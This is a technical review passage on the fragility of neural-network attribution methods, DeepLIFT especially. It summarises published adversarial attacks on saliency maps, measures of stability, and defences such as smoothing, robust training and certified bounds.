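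Even random noise changed the pixel rankings considerably. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. The network's input has about 50,000 pixels, so the top 1,000 of two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 2%. The noise therefore preserved some of the ranking, and they note that it changed small areas of the maps but left their overall shape largely intact. The overlap between top-1,000 lists can fall sharply even when credit only moves between neighbouring pixels.

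The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks reduced both measures by about the same amount, and far more than noise of the same size did. The centre-of-mass attack changed the maps most visibly. The network's confidence did not change significantly. In one photograph, which the network correctly labels as a trailer truck, the targeted attack moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it, both for DeepLIFT and for the other two methods. There are no average figures for targeted attacks, because someone has to choose a meaningful region in each image.

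Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. The attack also worked on deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP, in a smaller test on 100 images, so methods that don't use the gradient directly can also be vulnerable.

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network they had trained themselves on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. Integrated gradients was again the most robust method, and the maps were less fragile than on ImageNet. They take the lower fragility as support for their theory that fragility grows with the number of inputs, but the support is weak because the network and the type of baseline image also changed. They also measured top-100 overlap on these images, where two random sets of 100 pixels out of 1,024 would overlap by about 10%.

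### Producing a chosen explanation

Moving credit to a cloud is alarming enough, but Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the altered image reproduce an entire map of their choice. If h is the attribution method, hᵗ the target map and g the network's full vector of outputs, they minimise

‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

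The second term, weighted by γ, penalises any change in the outputs. This is stricter than only keeping the label the same, because confidence can drop sharply without changing the label. The attack used softplus during the search and the original network for the final test.

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 images for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, an older and larger classifier. The methods included gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP, but not DeepLIFT. In one example, a manipulated photograph of a dog has the attribution map of a photograph of a cat. In another, the map shows a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001.

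*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) did include DeepLIFT, and its attack needs much less information. The attack uses only the outputs and the map returned for each submitted image, not the network's weights or gradients. In each round, the program adds random patterns to the image, submits the results, and shifts the image towards patterns that bring the map closer to the target while preserving the outputs. The limit was 50,000 submissions per image.

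The tests used 100 pairs of images in each set-up, with VGG16, MobileNet and Inception-v3. The predicted label never changed, and in the printed examples the DeepLIFT map of the altered image closely resembles the target map. The simple gradient was the easiest to manipulate. On Inception-v3, DeepLIFT was about as robust as LRP and gradient times input.

The average errors that Vitrack Tamam and colleagues report are harder to interpret than their pictures. On VGG16 with ImageNet, the mean squared error between the achieved map and the target was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the maps are scaled to add up to one, as Dombrowski and colleagues' maps are, the typical error per pixel is 0.00003, which is larger than the average pixel's score of 0.00002. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also observe that a smaller error does not always make an attack more convincing. Their objective has no term that keeps the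 altered image close to the original, and the distance between the two roughly tripled as submissions rose from 10,000 to 50,000. The attack can clearly work on DeepLIFT, but these figures do not show how often it produces a convincing copy of the target.

### An attack on a vision transformer

All of these networks are convolutional. The preprint *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) tested DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and the simple gradient on both a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16). A transformer splits the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them.

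Their attack takes a single step. For a photograph of a dog, they find the class the network considers second most likely, say cat, and take an image the network very confidently classifies as a cat. They compute the attribution map of the cat image, select the values with the highest positive scores, and blend a little of the cat image into the dog image at those positions. The attacker chooses what share of the values to blend and how strongly. For comparison, they add random noise at matching settings.

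They measured the total absolute change in the scores as a percentage of the original map's total absolute score. If both maps have the same total, this percentage can reach 200%. The table shows the results for blending 10% of the values at a strength of 3%. This blending changed the network's confidence by about one percentage point on average.

| Network | Method | Change from attack | Change from noise |
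|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Simple gradient | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 40.7% | 38.7% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepSHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B16 | Simple gradient | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 37.9% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B16 | DeepSHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% |

On ResNet-18, the attack changes DeepSHAP maps barely more than noise does. With 5% of the values or fewer, noise changed the maps more than the attack did at every blending strength. Pesce and colleagues' claim that their method significantly outperforms noise therefore does not hold for DeepSHAP on this network at the settings where the attack is hardest to see. The maps are still unstable without an attacker, since noise alone can change them by a third.

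On the transformer, the attack changed the explanations much more than noise did, and DeepSHAP was the most fragile of the three methods. Noise moved the transformer's confidence less than ResNet-18's (0.18 against 0.43 percentage points), but these steadier predictions did not protect the explanations from the attack. Some of DeepSHAP's fragility may come from Captum, the software Pesce and colleagues used, which can miss nonlinear operations. Transformers contain several kinds of these that ResNet-18 lacks. Checking summation-to-delta on the transformer would help show whether Captum contributed.

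### Why many tiny changes add up

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility using the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ of the network's score S. A small change δ to the input changes the gradient by approximately H · δ. In a linear model, H is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere, so no attack can change it.

They then take a single weighted sum followed by a smooth nonlinear function, S = f(w · x). The gradient for feature i is wᵢ · f′(w · x), and the relative change in it is approximately

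(w · δ) · f″(w · x) / f′(w · x)

An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε gets the most out of w · δ by raising the features with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. The result is

w · δ = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Each nudge is tiny, but all of them push the sum in the same direction. If the weight vector has length 1 and all d weights are the same size, 1/√d, the sum moves by ε · √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (three colours per pixel), so ε = 0.01 moves the sum by 0.55. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the same ε moves the sum by 3.9.

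This one-unit model is incomplete, however, because the relative change is the same for every feature, so each feature keeps its share of the credit. The map therefore does not change by the measures that Ghorbani and colleagues use in their experiments.

The ranking can change only if the network has at least two units, a case covered in an appendix to their paper. With S = v₁f(w₁ · x) + v₂f(w₂ · x) + …, the gradient is a mixture of the weight patterns w₁, w₂ and so on, in proportions that depend on x. An attacker can change the sum entering one unit while barely changing the others, which gives that unit's pattern a larger or smaller share of the map. The change to that sum still grows with the number of inputs, so the argument about dimension holds here too.

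The appendix also shows why the prediction can stay the same. In the one-unit model, the explanation and the output change fastest in the same direction. With several units whose patterns do not overlap, the explanation changes fastest along a single unit's pattern, while the output changes fastest along the mixture of all the patterns. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal. Any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this shows only that the two directions are unrelated. That is enough for an attacker to change the explanation without changing the prediction.

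### Curvature

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and its gradient changes only where two pieces meet. Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric account of both smooth networks and the kinks in ReLU networks.

The images for which the network gives exactly the same output as for x form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to this surface. An attack that preserves the output moves along it. If the surface were flat, the perpendicular direction would be the same everywhere, and the relative sizes of the values in the gradient map would not change. A large change in these relative sizes over a short distance means the surface bends sharply.

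Their theorem puts a limit on the change. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and p₀ be two nearby points on the surface. For a network with softplus units whose gradient does not come too close to zero,

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the distance measured along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. As β grows and softplus approaches the ReLU, the bends turn into kinks and the limit goes to infinity. Two images that are almost identical pixel by pixel can still be far apart along a crumpled surface, so distance matters as well as curvature.

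The theorem puts an upper limit on how much the explanation can change, so high curvature allows large changes but doesn't guarantee them. Large changes do occur in the experiments. A smaller β lowers the limit, which suggests reducing β as a defence.

### Which parts apply to DeepLIFT

Both accounts concern the gradient at the input, which DeepLIFT does not use. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule matches gradient times input only on certain networks with certain baselines, and there both accounts would apply with little change. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) calls the two methods equivalent. Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods that propagate credit through the layers, but leave the theory for future work.

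Much of the extension follows from the Rescale rule, which scores feature i as Δxᵢ, its difference from the baseline, times a modified gradient. An attack can change either factor.

Even a linear model's scores are not perfectly stable, because the score wᵢΔxᵢ changes whenever xᵢ does. This effect is small for the pixels that matter most. If a pixel differs from the baseline by 80, changing it by 8 changes its score by 10%. If it differs by 4, the same change can triple its score, but such pixels rarely rank near the top. The new score is also accurate, since the pixel's contribution to the linear model's output has changed by the same amount.

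The large changes come from the modified gradient. By the same argument about dimension, many coordinated nudges move the sum entering a unit by ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|), whichever attribution method is used. But DeepLIFT responds differently to that movement, because the slope of the Rescale multiplier is at most 1/|h₀|, where h₀ is the unit's baseline value. If h₀ = −10, the movement of 0.55 in the CIFAR-10 example changes the multiplier by at most 0.06, and the movement of 3.9 in the ImageNet example changes it by at most 0.39. If h₀ is close to zero, there is almost no protection.

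Softplus also limits how quickly DeepLIFT's Rescale ratio can change. The derivative of softplus changes at a rate of at most β/4. The ratio is the average of that derivative between the baseline value and the actual value. Because the baseline value is fixed, the ratio changes at a rate of at most β/8.

However, the surface of constant output does not determine a DeepLIFT map. The map also depends on the baseline and the network's internal structure, and it is generally not perpendicular to the surface. Bounding the surface's curvature therefore does not bound how much DeepLIFT's scores can change.

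### Is the network or the method fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the network is fragile and that the attribution method is "doing what it is supposed to do". A gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel at one input. The attack changes the input, and the new map correctly shows the sensitivity there. Nielsen and colleagues, however, list insensitivity to small changes that don't affect the decision among the crucial properties every explanation method should have, so by their standard a method that lacks it is at fault.

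For the gradient, Ghorbani and colleagues have the better argument. A gradient can be checked by changing one pixel slightly and measuring the change in the output, and it passes this check both before and after the attack. The sensitivities of the original and attacked images differ, so a method that gave the same values for both would be wrong about at least one.

But a correct gradient can still be of little use. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show why. Natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. One can keep a function's values on that surface and freely choose how fast it changes in directions that lead off it. Two networks could therefore agree on every natural photograph yet have very different gradient maps. Each map would be correct for its own network, but would largely describe how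 that network reacts to images unlike natural photographs.

DeepLIFT's scores are harder to defend this way, because no simple measurement can confirm that they divide credit correctly among the inputs. Sometimes a jump in the scores reflects a real change, as in the min network, where it occurs when a different input starts to limit the output.

In other cases it corresponds to nothing in the output. Subtracting one of Sundararajan and colleagues' two equivalent networks from the other gives

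y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two halves are always equal, so y is zero for every input. This function has no sensitivity at all and nothing that could be fragile. With a zero baseline, these are the scores:

| Input | Output | Rescale scores | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.99) | 0 | −1.97 and 1.97 | 0 and 0 |
| (3, 2.01) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

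The Rescale scores jump between the two points although the function is constant, and they satisfy summation-to-delta at both. The jump arguably reflects a change inside the network, where the outer ReLU of each half switches off, but the effects of the two ReLUs cancel exactly in the output. Since the user asked what contributed to the output, it is misleading to answer that at (3, 1.99) x₁ lowered it by 1.97 and x₂ raised it by 1.97, when neither input has any effect on it.

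A trained network is unlikely to contain two halves that cancel perfectly, so the example proves only that DeepLIFT can be fragile when the network's function is not. Experiments are needed to show how much of DeepLIFT's fragility in practice comes from the method rather than the network. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked DeepLIFT and integrated gradients using the same network, photographs and baseline, and integrated gradients was more robust. If the network were solely responsible, we would expect the two methods to be equally robust. The comparison is not conclusive, though, because integrated gradients may be harder for this particular search to attack.

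Pesce and colleagues' results also suggest that a method's robustness depends on the model. Of their three methods, DeepSHAP's explanations changed least on ResNet-18 and most on the transformer, at the settings in the table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), traces manipulation and other failures to the mathematical choices built into each method, such as the baseline, the path and the rule for passing credit backward. That diagnosis fits DeepLIFT better than the plain gradient, which needs neither a baseline nor a special rule for nonlinearities.

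A more direct test would be to attack DeepLIFT and then compute integrated gradients on the same altered image with the same baseline. Integrated gradients does not depend on how the network is wired, so if its map hardly changed while DeepLIFT's changed a lot, the change would come mostly from DeepLIFT's rules. If both maps changed in the same way, Ghorbani and colleagues' defence would be much stronger.

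## Measuring stability and improving it

Ghorbani and colleagues compared maps by their highest-scored pixels and by the ranking of all pixels, while Pesce and colleagues added up the changes in the scores. Such measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of maps, so a claim that one method is more stable than another means little unless we know how the researchers measured stability.

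### Four measures

Write A(x) for the attribution map of an input x, and x′ for a slightly changed input. Four measures are common:

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features in A(x) that are also among the k highest in A(x′).
- Rank correlation compares the order of all features. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and dᵢ is the number of places by which feature i moved. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.
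- The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, is the largest value of ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within a small distance ε of x. The bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length.
- Max-sensitivity is the largest value of ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ within a given distance, without the division.

The first two metrics compare two given maps, and higher values mean more stability. The other two measure the worst change near x, and lower values mean more stability.

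Suppose a model has five features, and two changed inputs, each at a distance of 0.1 from the original, give these maps:

| Input | Scores | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation | Change in map / change in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 9, 8, 1, 0 | | | |
| First change | 10, 8.4, 8.6, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| Second change | 20, 18, 16, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 157 |

The second change did no harm as measured by top-2 overlap and rank correlation, but its Lipschitz ratio was about 18 times worse than that of the first. Which measure is appropriate depends on how the scores are used. A biologist choosing the two most important letters for an experiment would pick the same two if all the scores doubled. But someone who reads the scores as amounts, which is a natural reading given summation-to-delta, would be misled unless the output difference doubled too.

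The last two measures can also give conflicting results. In the min network with a zero baseline, the inputs (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00) are 0.014 apart and their Rescale maps are 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100. The scores swap just as completely when the inputs are closer, so the Lipschitz estimate grows without limit as the distance shrinks, while max-sensitivity over a small distance stays near 1.4. Max-sensitivity therefore measures the size of the jump that the Lipschitz estimate detects.

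Both measures also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes the measures ten times as large, which matters when comparing methods whose scores have different units, such as the gradient and gradient times input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied their estimate to seven methods, but not to DeepLIFT: the simple gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) and occlusion (which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes). Gradient times input and LRP each match DeepLIFT's Rescale rule on some networks, but this link is too narrow to extend the results to DeepLIFT.

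They set ε to 0.1 and looked for the worst nearby input with a search that uses earlier trials to choose each new one. The search ran 200 trials per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. Because it can miss the worst case, the true values may be higher than the estimates. The formula also doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, although the argument for the formula depends on that condition.

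When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, the worst change their search found lowered the probability of the predicted class only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. They conclude that most of these methods are not robust, and that those that only query the model, such as LIME, are less stable than those that use its gradients.

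### When a shift of one pixel counts as a total change

Top-k overlap doesn't account for how far the highlighted pixels move. If they are scattered and each moves one place to the right, the overlap can fall to zero, although the map would look the same to a viewer. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that such shifts account for much of the reported fragility and are why random noise can look like a strong attack.

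Their corrected measures, which they call LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), count a top k pixel in one map as preserved if the other map has a top k pixel within a square window centered on it, 2w + 1 pixels on each side. With w = 0, this is the ordinary overlap. One version measures the share of the original map's top pixels that have a match in the new map, and the other measures the share of the new map's top pixels that have a match in the original.

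The correction raises the measured overlap substantially. For integrated gradients on the small-image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack reduced the ordinary overlap to about 40%, but with w = 1, more than 90% of the original top pixels still had a match. On one photograph of a flower, the overlap rose from 14% without the correction to 37% with w = 1 and 62% with w = 2.

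Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing the top pixels one at a time, excluding the window around each chosen pixel before picking the highest-scored pixel that remains. This spreads the chosen pixels over the image. On the flower photograph, combining this procedure with the w = 2 window raised the share of new top pixels with a match to 95%.

They included DeepLIFT in a test that added random noise to ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, a common classifier. The ordinary overlap was 0.29. It rose to 0.76 with a window of w = 3, and to 0.85 when they also spread out the pixels.

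These figures are less reassuring when compared with chance. A window of w = 3 covers 49 pixels. If two unrelated maps each had 1,000 top pixels scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, about 62% of them would count as preserved, compared with 2% under the ordinary overlap. Real maps are clustered, which lowers the chance level, but spreading out the pixels raises it again. For scattered pixels, DeepLIFT's 0.29 under the ordinary overlap is about fourteen times the chance level, while its 0.76 with the window is only moderately above it. The criticism of the ordinary overlap is right, but a wide window makes it hard to tell a stable map from an unrelated one.

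Kamath and colleagues also showed people a flower photograph with two maps, one of the original and one of an altered version, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with their measure and 30% with top-k overlap. But the way they counted favours their measure. They counted an answer for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original's map. They counted it for their own measure if the person found the maps the same, preferred the altered version's map, or found both relevant to the image but different from each other. That last answer is at best weak support for a measure that rates the maps as similar.

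An attacker who knows about the windows might aim for larger shifts. But when Kamath and colleagues rewrote the attack to minimise their own measure, it became weaker by both measures. They take this to mean that attacks on such measures may need new ideas, so this first attempt's failure is not evidence that the maps are safe.

### Changes without an attacker

Most DeepLIFT users don't face attackers, but their inputs can still vary slightly because sensors are noisy and patients differ. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measured how stable explanations from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP are under small changes like these, using tabular data such as census records and credit histories.

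Adding noise to each column independently can create impossible records, such as a person whose years of work don't fit their age. The network was not trained on such records, so its behaviour on them may not matter. Vascotto and colleagues therefore move each record towards real data. They divide a held-out part of the data into clusters of about ten records and represent each cluster by its most central record. To alter a record, they find its cluster, choose one of the nearby central records at random, and move the numerical values about 5% of the way towards it. Each categorical value, such as a profession, has a 5% probability of switching to the central record's value. They make at least 100 altered copies, discard those for which the prediction changes, and average the rank correlations between the original record's explanation and those of the remaining copies.

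On the census data, explanations were more stable under these changes than under random noise. This may be partly because a 5% step towards a nearby record can be smaller than the noise, and the steps in the two procedures do not correspond. DeepLIFT and LRP were more stable than integrated gradients here, but Vascotto and colleagues note that the order depends on the data. Ghorbani and colleagues had found integrated gradients the most robust on images, so neither result supports a general ranking.

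Vascotto and colleagues also merged the three methods' rankings into one explanation per record, giving less importance to features whose sign the methods disagreed on. They called a record robust if its average rank correlation was at least 0.80 and nearby records were similarly stable. They called it uncertain if only the first condition held.

| Data set | Robust | Uncertain | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
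| Ocean | 79.1% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Census income | 63.4% | 7.1% | 29.5% |
| Home-equity credit | 62.8% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| White wine | 7.5% | 26.5% | 66.0% |
| Mushrooms | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The threshold is arbitrary, and Vascotto and colleagues suggest a lower one for some data sets. All the networks classified the mushrooms with perfect accuracy, yet the last row shows that the rankings in their explanations can still change with every small step.

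Unstable explanations are sometimes a sign of doubtful predictions. On the credit data, three networks of different sizes gave the same prediction for 82% of the records with robust explanations but only 56% of the others. On a data set of beans, the figures were 95% and 96%, so stability did not help identify doubtful predictions there.

### What the reliability axioms prove about DeepLIFT

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, a preprint, ask for stability in more than one respect. They state four axioms:

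1. A small change in the input should change the explanation by at most a constant times the size of the change.
2. When two features come to carry the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, merging them should not alter the explanation.
3. Small updates to the model should cause only small changes in the explanation.
4. A slight shift in the data should cause only a slight shift in the average explanation.

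The reliability score for each kind of change depends on Δ, the average distance between the old and new explanations. The score is 1/(1 + Δ), so it is 1 if the explanations never change and approaches 0 as Δ grows.

Sengupta and colleagues state in one proposition that DeepLIFT satisfies axioms 1, 3 and 4 "away from activation-boundary transitions" but violates axiom 2 in general. An activation boundary is a set of inputs at which some ReLU switches on or off. These boundaries divide the input space into regions within which the network is linear. Sengupta and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT's multipliers are also constant within each region, so the scores are M(x − x₀) for a fixed matrix M, where x₀ is the baseline. Changing the input by δ without leaving the region then changes the scores by exactly Mδ.

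That step does not hold for the Rescale rule, whose multipliers can vary within a region. For the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with a zero baseline, the scores at (3, 1) are 1.5 and −0.5. Raising x₁ to 3.1 switches no unit on or off, but it raises the outer ReLU's multiplier from 0.5 to 0.524, and the scores become 1.62 and −0.52. If the multipliers stayed constant, the scores would be 1.55 and −0.5. The conclusion about axiom 1 still holds because the multiplier changes smoothly inside a region, but the bound's constant differs from the one in the proof.

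A more serious limitation is that the proposition's condition excludes activation boundaries, where all the jumps in the worked examples happen. At (1.00, 1.01), the min network's boundary is 0.007 away. DeepLIFT satisfies axiom 1 there for any smaller change, but a slightly larger one can swap the scores. A trained network has many thousands of units, each with its own boundary, so the boundary-free region around a photograph may be tiny. The ordinary gradient of a ReLU network also satisfies axiom 1 in this sense, since it is constant within each region. Satisfying the axiom this way therefore doesn't rule out any of the fragility that the attacks exposed.

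The argument about axiom 2 uses a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with two identical features and different weights. Sengupta and colleagues want features that carry the same information to get equal scores. With weights 3 and 1 and both features equal to 1, DeepLIFT gives scores of 3 and 1, so it fails the axiom because it is faithful to the model. Equal scores make sense for someone studying the weather, since Celsius shouldn't matter three times as much as Fahrenheit. But an engineer about to delete the first column should know that the model gives it three times as much weight as the second.

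Their experiments are a poor basis for comparing methods. The table of average changes includes a negative entry for SHAP, although the changes are distances, which can't be negative. The team's own method scores best because its change is zero by construction.

### Smoothing the map or the network

The simplest remedy for instability is to average each pixel's score with those of its neighbours. Kamath and colleagues proved that this never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. Averaging loses fine detail, which matters little in a photograph of a flower but a great deal in DNA, where a single letter can determine whether a protein binds.

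Another option is to average the maps from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad does this for the gradient, and the same procedure works with DeepLIFT. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input of the min network and keep the baseline at zero. At (1.00, 1.01), the noise makes i₁ the larger input 47% of the time, so each input gets the credit in roughly half of the copies. The table shows the average scores and the effect of smoothing the network instead.

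| Version | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.00 |
| Rescale, averaged over noise | 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.50 |
| Rescale, softplus with β = 10 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 |

Averaging over noise reduces the Lipschitz ratio for this pair from 100 to about 5. However, computing time grows with the number of noisy copies, so DeepLIFT loses its advantage of needing only one backward pass. The scores also sum to 0.95 instead of the output difference of 1.00, because the smaller of two noisy numbers is on average lower than the smaller of the originals.

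A third option is to average the explanations from several methods. Vascotto and colleagues merged DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP in this way. The merged explanation is no more stable than the most stable of the three, and its stability is closer to their average. It is more cautious, though, because features on which the methods disagree move down the ranking.

One can also smooth the network by replacing each ReLU with softplus, as Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem suggests for the gradient. This also smooths the Rescale multiplier, and with β = 10 the min network's scores barely change between the two inputs.

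Replacing the ReLUs with softplus also changes the network's output. Softplus differs from the ReLU by up to log(2)/β, or 0.07 for β = 10, and at (1.00, 1.01) the smoothed network outputs 0.94 instead of 1.00. In a deep network, such differences can build up from layer to layer. Keeping the ReLUs for predictions and using softplus only for explanations avoids any loss of accuracy, but the attribution map then describes a different network from the one that made the prediction.

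### Training for stable maps

Instead of repairing the maps afterwards, one can train the network so that its maps are stable from the start. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, a framework whose name stands for "framework for attributional robustness", add a penalty to the usual training objective. For every training example x, training minimises

loss(x) + λ · max d(A(x′), A*(x))

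The maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. A* is a target map, normally the network's map of the unchanged input, and d measures how different two maps are. λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. Each training step therefore includes an attack, which searches for the nearby input whose map differs most from A*. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce that difference.

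Ivankay and colleagues built two versions. AAT uses this objective unchanged, while AdvAAT also evaluates the classification loss at the attacked input so that the network learns to resist attacks on its predictions too. Both use integrated gradients with a zero baseline and compare attribution maps using Pearson correlation, because top-k overlap and rank correlation change in steps, so their gradients can't guide the search.

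They tested the trained networks on five image collections, using an attack on top-k overlap. On the two simplest collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the networks' maps were more stable than those from earlier training methods. On the other three, small colour photographs, traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet, the results were comparable to those of the best earlier methods. Training is slow because every step of the inner attack requires an integrated gradients map, which takes many gradient computations.

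In principle, the penalty works with any smooth attribution method, but Ivankay and colleagues trained and tested with integrated gradients. They also found that the measured robustness depends on the softplus β the attack uses to find its direction. A network may therefore look stable because the attacker chose an unsuitable β.

There is direct evidence on DeepLIFT for a related method, adversarial training. It exposes the network to attacked images during training so that its predictions resist such attacks, and does not look at attributions at all. Kamath and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one under random noise on ImageNet:

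| Method | Top-k overlap, ordinary | Top-k overlap, adversarially trained | With w = 3 window, ordinary | With w = 3 window, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training clearly helps on small data sets but that the benefit disappears on large ones. This fits the results for the gradient and integrated gradients, but for DeepLIFT the ordinary overlap nearly doubled, and 0.97 is far above chance even with the wide window. The result covers only one network and one kind of noise, and they do not explain why DeepLIFT should benefit so much more. Still, it is the most encouraging result for DeepLIFT among these remedies. Adversarial training takes longer and usually loses some accuracy on ordinary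 images.

### Bounds that hold for every small change

A map that survives one attack may fail against a better one. A proof that no small change can alter the scores by more than a certain amount would settle the matter. Such proofs are easiest for methods that remove a feature, by replacing it with a fixed value, and record the change in the output. Suppose the output F never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the input moves by δ, the output with the feature and the output without it each change by at most L‖δ‖, so the score changes by at most

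2L‖δ‖

The Shapley value is an average of such differences, so the same limit applies. For the minimum of two numbers, L is 1, so no Shapley score can change by more than 0.028 between (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00), and both scores actually stay at 0.50.

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule has no bound of this form. Subtracting one of Sundararajan and colleagues' two equivalent networks from the other gives a network whose output is always zero. Its L is 0, so the bound would allow no change in the scores, but the Rescale scores still jump. The output alone cannot limit DeepLIFT's scores because they also depend on values inside the network.

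Sengupta and colleagues state a similar general bound, which multiplies the model's sensitivity by the explanation's. The bound does not cover DeepLIFT, because it treats the explanation as a function of the model's output. The min network outputs 1.00 at both (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00), so such an explanation would have to be the same for both inputs, but DeepLIFT's explanations are opposite.

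Averaging over noise does provide a guarantee for DeepLIFT, whatever the network looks like inside. If a score always lies within a range of length R, and one averages it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then moving the input by δ changes the average by at most

R · ‖δ‖ / (σ · √(2π))

This holds because the noisy copies of the two inputs overlap, and only the part that does not overlap can make the scores differ. In the min network, a range of 1.3 covers nearly all the noisy copies. With σ = 0.1, the limit for the swapped inputs is 0.07, and each score actually changes by 0.05.

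For photographs, the guarantee is nearly useless. If an attacker may change each of 150,528 colour values by 8 out of 255, the total distance is about 12 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. A limit of R holds without any proof, and getting below it would require a σ of about 5. Noise five times the full range of brightness would leave nothing of the picture. The guarantee is more useful for tables with a few dozen columns, where small changes add up to a smaller distance.

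### Whether a steadier map is a truer one

Sengupta and colleagues compared gradient times input and two other simple explanations with a deliberately useless one that returns the same scores for every input. The useless explanation gets a perfect reliability score. They measured stability over time and usefulness, using R² for usefulness. R² shows how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the outcome (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average).

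| Explanation | Stability over time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average map for all inputs | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In this comparison, the more stable explanations are less useful. The evidence is limited because three of the four explanations are artificial, and because R² measures whether features help predict the outcome, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Still, it casts doubt on Sengupta and colleagues' statement that an explanation must be reliable to be useful, since the most useful explanation in their table is the least stable.

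Sengupta and colleagues found a similar result when they tested integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 photographs. The maps scored 0.99 for stability under noise, but deleting pixels in order of their attribution scores produced an erratic curve, and the maps mostly highlighted edges. They take this as a reason to treat reliability and faithfulness as separate properties.

Averaging over noise and training affect faithfulness differently. Averaging gives scores that describe the area around an input rather than the input itself. In the min network, scores of 0.50 and 0.45 are a good description of what happens around (1.00, 1.01), where either input could easily be the smaller one. For that exact input they are worse than 1.00 and 0, for the same reason that RevealCancel's even split is. Training changes the model, so the steadier maps may be perfectly faithful to the new network, but they don't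 explain decisions the old one made.

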